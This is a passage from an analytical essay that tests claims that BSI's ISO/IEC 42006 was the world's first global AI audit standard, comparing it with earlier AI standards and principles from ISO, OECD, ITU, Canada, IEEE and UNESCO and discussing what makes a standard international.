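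Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit ‘wild west’ with first global standard* narrowed the headline's claim in the text, to the first "of its kind". The headline also implied that the UK was regulating AI audits, but BSI is not a regulator and the standard is voluntary. UKTN's *BSI publishes ‘world first’ international standard for AI audits* wrongly described the standard as covering "the use of AI in audits", such as an accountant using a chatbot to check a company's books. The UK's audit regulator had published guidance on that subject a month earlier, which may explain the mistake.

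In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), Esther Mallowah warned that ISO/IEC 42006 applies to "a very specific audit", that of an AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001. It does not cover "any and all AI audit and assurance activities", though people sometimes assume it does. Mallowah is head of tech policy at ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, and also sits on BSI's AI committee.

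Her point weakens BSI's promise to protect buyers from a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI told the Financial Times that hundreds of firms offer audits of companies that use AI, for example in self-driving cars and cancer detection. A firm that tests cancer-detection software can ignore ISO/IEC 42006 and still call its work an AI audit, and so can the consultant who calculated selection rates for Pinfold's CV-screening tool.

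### What the words leave open

Whether ISO/IEC 42006 was first could depend on which date is used, and it has at least five possible dates. ISO (2025) released the final draft on 5 February 2025 and published the standard on 6 July. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), came out two days later. BSI issued its press release on 21 July and planned a launch for 31 July. Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, therefore told readers that publication was due on 31 July, more than three weeks after the text had gone on sale. The choice does not seem to matter here, since no rival appears to have come out between these dates. If one had, the publication date would be the fairest to use, because committee members can still vote down a draft.

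"Global" can refer to who could take part in writing the text or to who uses it. "Standard" can mean principles, guidance or certifiable requirements, and the International Chamber of Commerce notes that people sometimes confuse standards with other voluntary instruments, such as principles and codes of conduct. A standard can also cover AI in general, management systems, auditors or individual AI systems. These distinctions give 24 categories (2 × 3 × 4), and each could have a different first standard.

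### The candidates

International AI standards date back to at least 1995, so no recent document was the first. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 2382-28 on 27 December 1995 (IEC, 1995). This 25-page vocabulary, with "Artificial intelligence" in its title, covered basic AI concepts and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), but required nothing of AI developers. It came from JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO and IEC withdrew it in 2015, when a combined vocabulary replaced it.

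On 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which describes itself as "the first intergovernmental standard on AI". The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries signed up. The announcement by OECD (2019) used the plainer term "intergovernmental policy guidelines". The same day, EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), from an American privacy group, called the principles "the first international standard for AI", so claims of this kind were already growing six years before ISO/IEC 42006.

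The OECD text contains five principles, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. It is not legally binding, and an auditor would have difficulty determining whether a company had failed to meet a goal as broad as "inclusive growth". It also recommends that governments promote "global technical standards" for AI, which suggests that its drafters did not consider the text itself to be such a standard.

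The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had a technical standard, ITU-T Y.3172, a month later. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 22 June 2019. The standard sets out how to build machine learning into 5G networks, so it covers one use of AI in one industry.

Canada's CAN/CIOSC 101 is the standard hardest to reconcile with the claim that ISO/IEC 42001 was the first global one. The CIO Strategy Council, a Canadian non-profit, consulted more than 100 experts over a year and published it by early October 2019. According to Global Government Forum's *Canadian CIO group publishes national AI standard* (2019), the council described it as the first "consensus-based" standard anywhere for using automated decision systems responsibly. The standard covered risk management, impact evaluation, appeals and monitoring, and the council said organisations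 could be "measured and tested for conformity" with its process. In IT World Canada's *Canada’s CIO Strategy Council publishes national AI standards*, the council's director called it an "international benchmark" for the management process that organisations developing AI should have.

BSI says in a press release that it published "the first AI management standard" in late 2023, meaning the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001. That claim is hard to defend because Canada had published auditable requirements for managing AI four years earlier. ISO's phrase, "AI management system standard", is safer if "management system" means the full cycle of policies, audits and reviews that ISO requires. The wording in ISO's help article is safer still because it describes ISO/IEC 42001 only as the first *international* standard, and the Canadian one was national.

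PHCPPros' *New Standard Now Available for Purchase via ANSI Webstore* describes ISO/IEC 42001 more broadly, as a "first-of-its-kind AI international standard that will enable certification". This claim is not limited to management systems, which makes IEEE 7000, a 2021 design standard, a relevant comparison. IEEE 7000 also contains requirements that an assessor can check, but it is not specifically about AI.

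UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. It calls the Recommendation the "first-ever global standard on AI ethics", and says in Global Issues' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) that there had been no universal standards until then. That is fair if "universal" means nearly every country, since UNESCO had 193 member states and the OECD principles had 42 signatories. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group with no stake in the claim, agreed in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) that it was the "first truly global framework on AI". But the United States, which had the largest AI companies, had left UNESCO and did not vote.

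ITU's report exaggerates when it calls the Recommendation the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics. The OECD principles, which cover fairness and human rights, came two and a half years earlier, and the same page of the report gives their date.

The claim to the first global standard for AI audits also fails, whether it refers to criteria for auditors or methods for checking an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 provided criteria in 2023. In June 2024, ITU published ITU-T F.781.2, which contains test protocols and evidence thresholds for medical software that uses machine learning. ITU's report lists it under "conformity and audit standards", next to ISO/IEC 42006, though ITU is classifying its own work. F.781.2 covers only one kind of product, but it came out a year before BSI's press release. ISO/IEC 42006's new contribution was a set of AI-specific rules on who may certify a management system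 and how.

| Date | Document | Kind | Who approved it | What it was first at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 1995 | ISO/IEC 2382-28 | Vocabulary | ISO and IEC | The earliest AI standard in this table |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | Principles | OECD governments, joined by six others | AI principles agreed between governments |
| 22 June 2019 | ITU-T Y.3172 | Technical framework | ITU | Nothing broad, as it covers one use in telecoms |
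| By 8 October 2019 | CAN/CIOSC 101 | Requirements | A Canadian standards body | A national standard for the ethical design and use of automated decision systems |
| 15 September 2021 | IEEE 7000 | Requirements for a design process | IEEE | Nothing specific to AI |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | Principles and policy advice | 193 member states | AI ethics principles with nearly worldwide backing |
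| 2022 | ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | ISO and IEC | Nothing broad, as the 1995 vocabulary preceded it |
| 2022 | ISO/IEC 38507 | Guidance for boards on governing AI | ISO and IEC | Not requirements, so no rival to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable requirements | ISO and IEC | International requirements for an AI management system |
| 13 June 2024 | ITU-T F.781.2 | Quality assessment requirements | ITU | Nothing broad, as it covers medical software |
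| 6 July 2025 | ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certification bodies | ISO and IEC | International requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems |

### What counts as global

Trade law gives publishers a practical reason to call their standards "international". The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards (Locks, 2023, *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*). Governments can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. The EU could use that exception to defend having a separate quality management standard written for the AI Act, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover everything the act requires.

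In 2000 the WTO's committee on the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards. WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) gives the full text:

- *Transparency* means publishing work plans and drafts, with enough time for written comments.
- *Openness* means that the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join and take part at every stage.
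- *Impartiality and consensus* means that the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- *Effectiveness and relevance* means responding to the needs of regulators and markets without distorting competition.
- *Coherence* means avoiding overlap with the work of other international bodies.
- The *development dimension* means finding practical ways to help developing countries take part.

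ISO and IEC do well on the formal tests. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents their procedures as a safeguard for these principles. Any country's national body can apply to take part, although only around forty are full members of SC 42, compared with 166 members of the WTO. That gap does not breach the openness principle, which concerns the right to join. The development dimension is harder to satisfy, because the WTO text says that developing countries must not be excluded "de facto". ITU's report confirms that many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to participate. The procedures behind ISO/IEC 42001 are therefore more international than the group of countries that took part in writing it.

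Under the fourth principle, standards should also be based on performance rather than design "whenever possible". A critic could count that against ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each company set its own performance targets. However, the agreement was made for trade in goods, where results are easier to specify.

The OECD principles fall short on openness. Non-member countries can sign up, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents, but its members control the text, and neither China nor India is a member. UNESCO gave nearly every government a vote on its Recommendation. That makes the Recommendation more global in one sense than anything from ISO, but it addresses governments and was not meant as a technical standard.

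Following WTO rules is not enough to make the Canadian standard international. According to IT World Canada's *Can standards help a CIO address AI/ML risks?*, the CIO Strategy Council's accreditation committed it to the WTO's code of good practice. But national standards bodies can also sign that code, and doing so does not make their standards international.

Whether IEEE standards count as international is disputed, because individuals and companies take part directly rather than through national delegations. Weiss (2016) argues that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body. IEEE 7000 could qualify on that reading. Weiss was writing for ASTM, an American organisation that also develops standards outside ISO and would gain from this reading. But the six principles support his argument, since they name no organisation.

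### Authorship and national adoption

"Global" can also mean used worldwide, and standards spread mainly through national adoption. CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 23894* describes how this works in Canada. A Canadian committee reviewed the international guidance on AI risk, found it acceptable for use in Canada and approved it without changes. CSA Group then published it as a national standard.

BSI did the same with ISO/IEC 42006. SC 42 prepared the text, and BSI added "BS" to the number of the British edition. Publishing a national edition does not make BSI the author, since Singapore has one too, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

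BSI had some part in writing the standard. Its press release says that it convened UK experts who "contributed", which is a fair account of a national body's role. But it also says that BSI "has now released" the world's first such standard, and it doesn't mention SC 42. A reader could easily conclude that the standard came from Britain, as the CDP Institute did in its headline.

BSI also gains commercially from the attention, because it sells both the standard and certification against ISO/IEC 42001. Its claims to be first came close together. In the same month, BMTA's *BSI launches global framework to assess ethical and operational impact of AI* (2025) described BSI's edition of ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, as the "first of its kind". In November, ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) announced that British and Dutch accreditation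 bodies had approved BSI to certify AI management systems. Each accreditation body has a first client, so many certification bodies can make a similar claim.

### Whether being first is a sign of quality

ISO can fairly claim that ISO/IEC 42001 was the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system. BSI's main claim about ISO/IEC 42006 is also sound if SC 42 gets the credit. Neither was the first AI standard, and ISO/IEC 42006 was not the first global standard for AI audits. The OECD and UNESCO can each defend a claim to be first on principles. These claims are compatible if each is precise about what came first.

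Even if a standard is the first global one, that establishes only its date. If anything, early versions deserve some extra caution, because their writers had little experience to draw on. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, partly to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. In 2024 it added text on misuse and on overriding or shutting down systems that risk causing undue harm. Certification bodies were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates well before ISO published the AI-specific rules for their work, so the earliest certificates came from auditors who had the least practice and worked under the least settled rules.

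Being first can also make a standard more useful because other organisations can build on it. The OECD reports that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN use its definition of an AI system or its account of the AI life cycle. A shared definition saves work even if a later one would have been slightly better. Such adoption is evidence of influence, but a poor standard can also spread if it arrives before its competitors.

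A buyer who wants to know whether ISO/IEC 42006 makes audits more reliable needs evidence other than its publication date. Two accredited certification bodies could audit Pinfold independently and then compare the nonconformities they found. If only one reported that an age test was missing, the standard would have failed to make their audits consistent.
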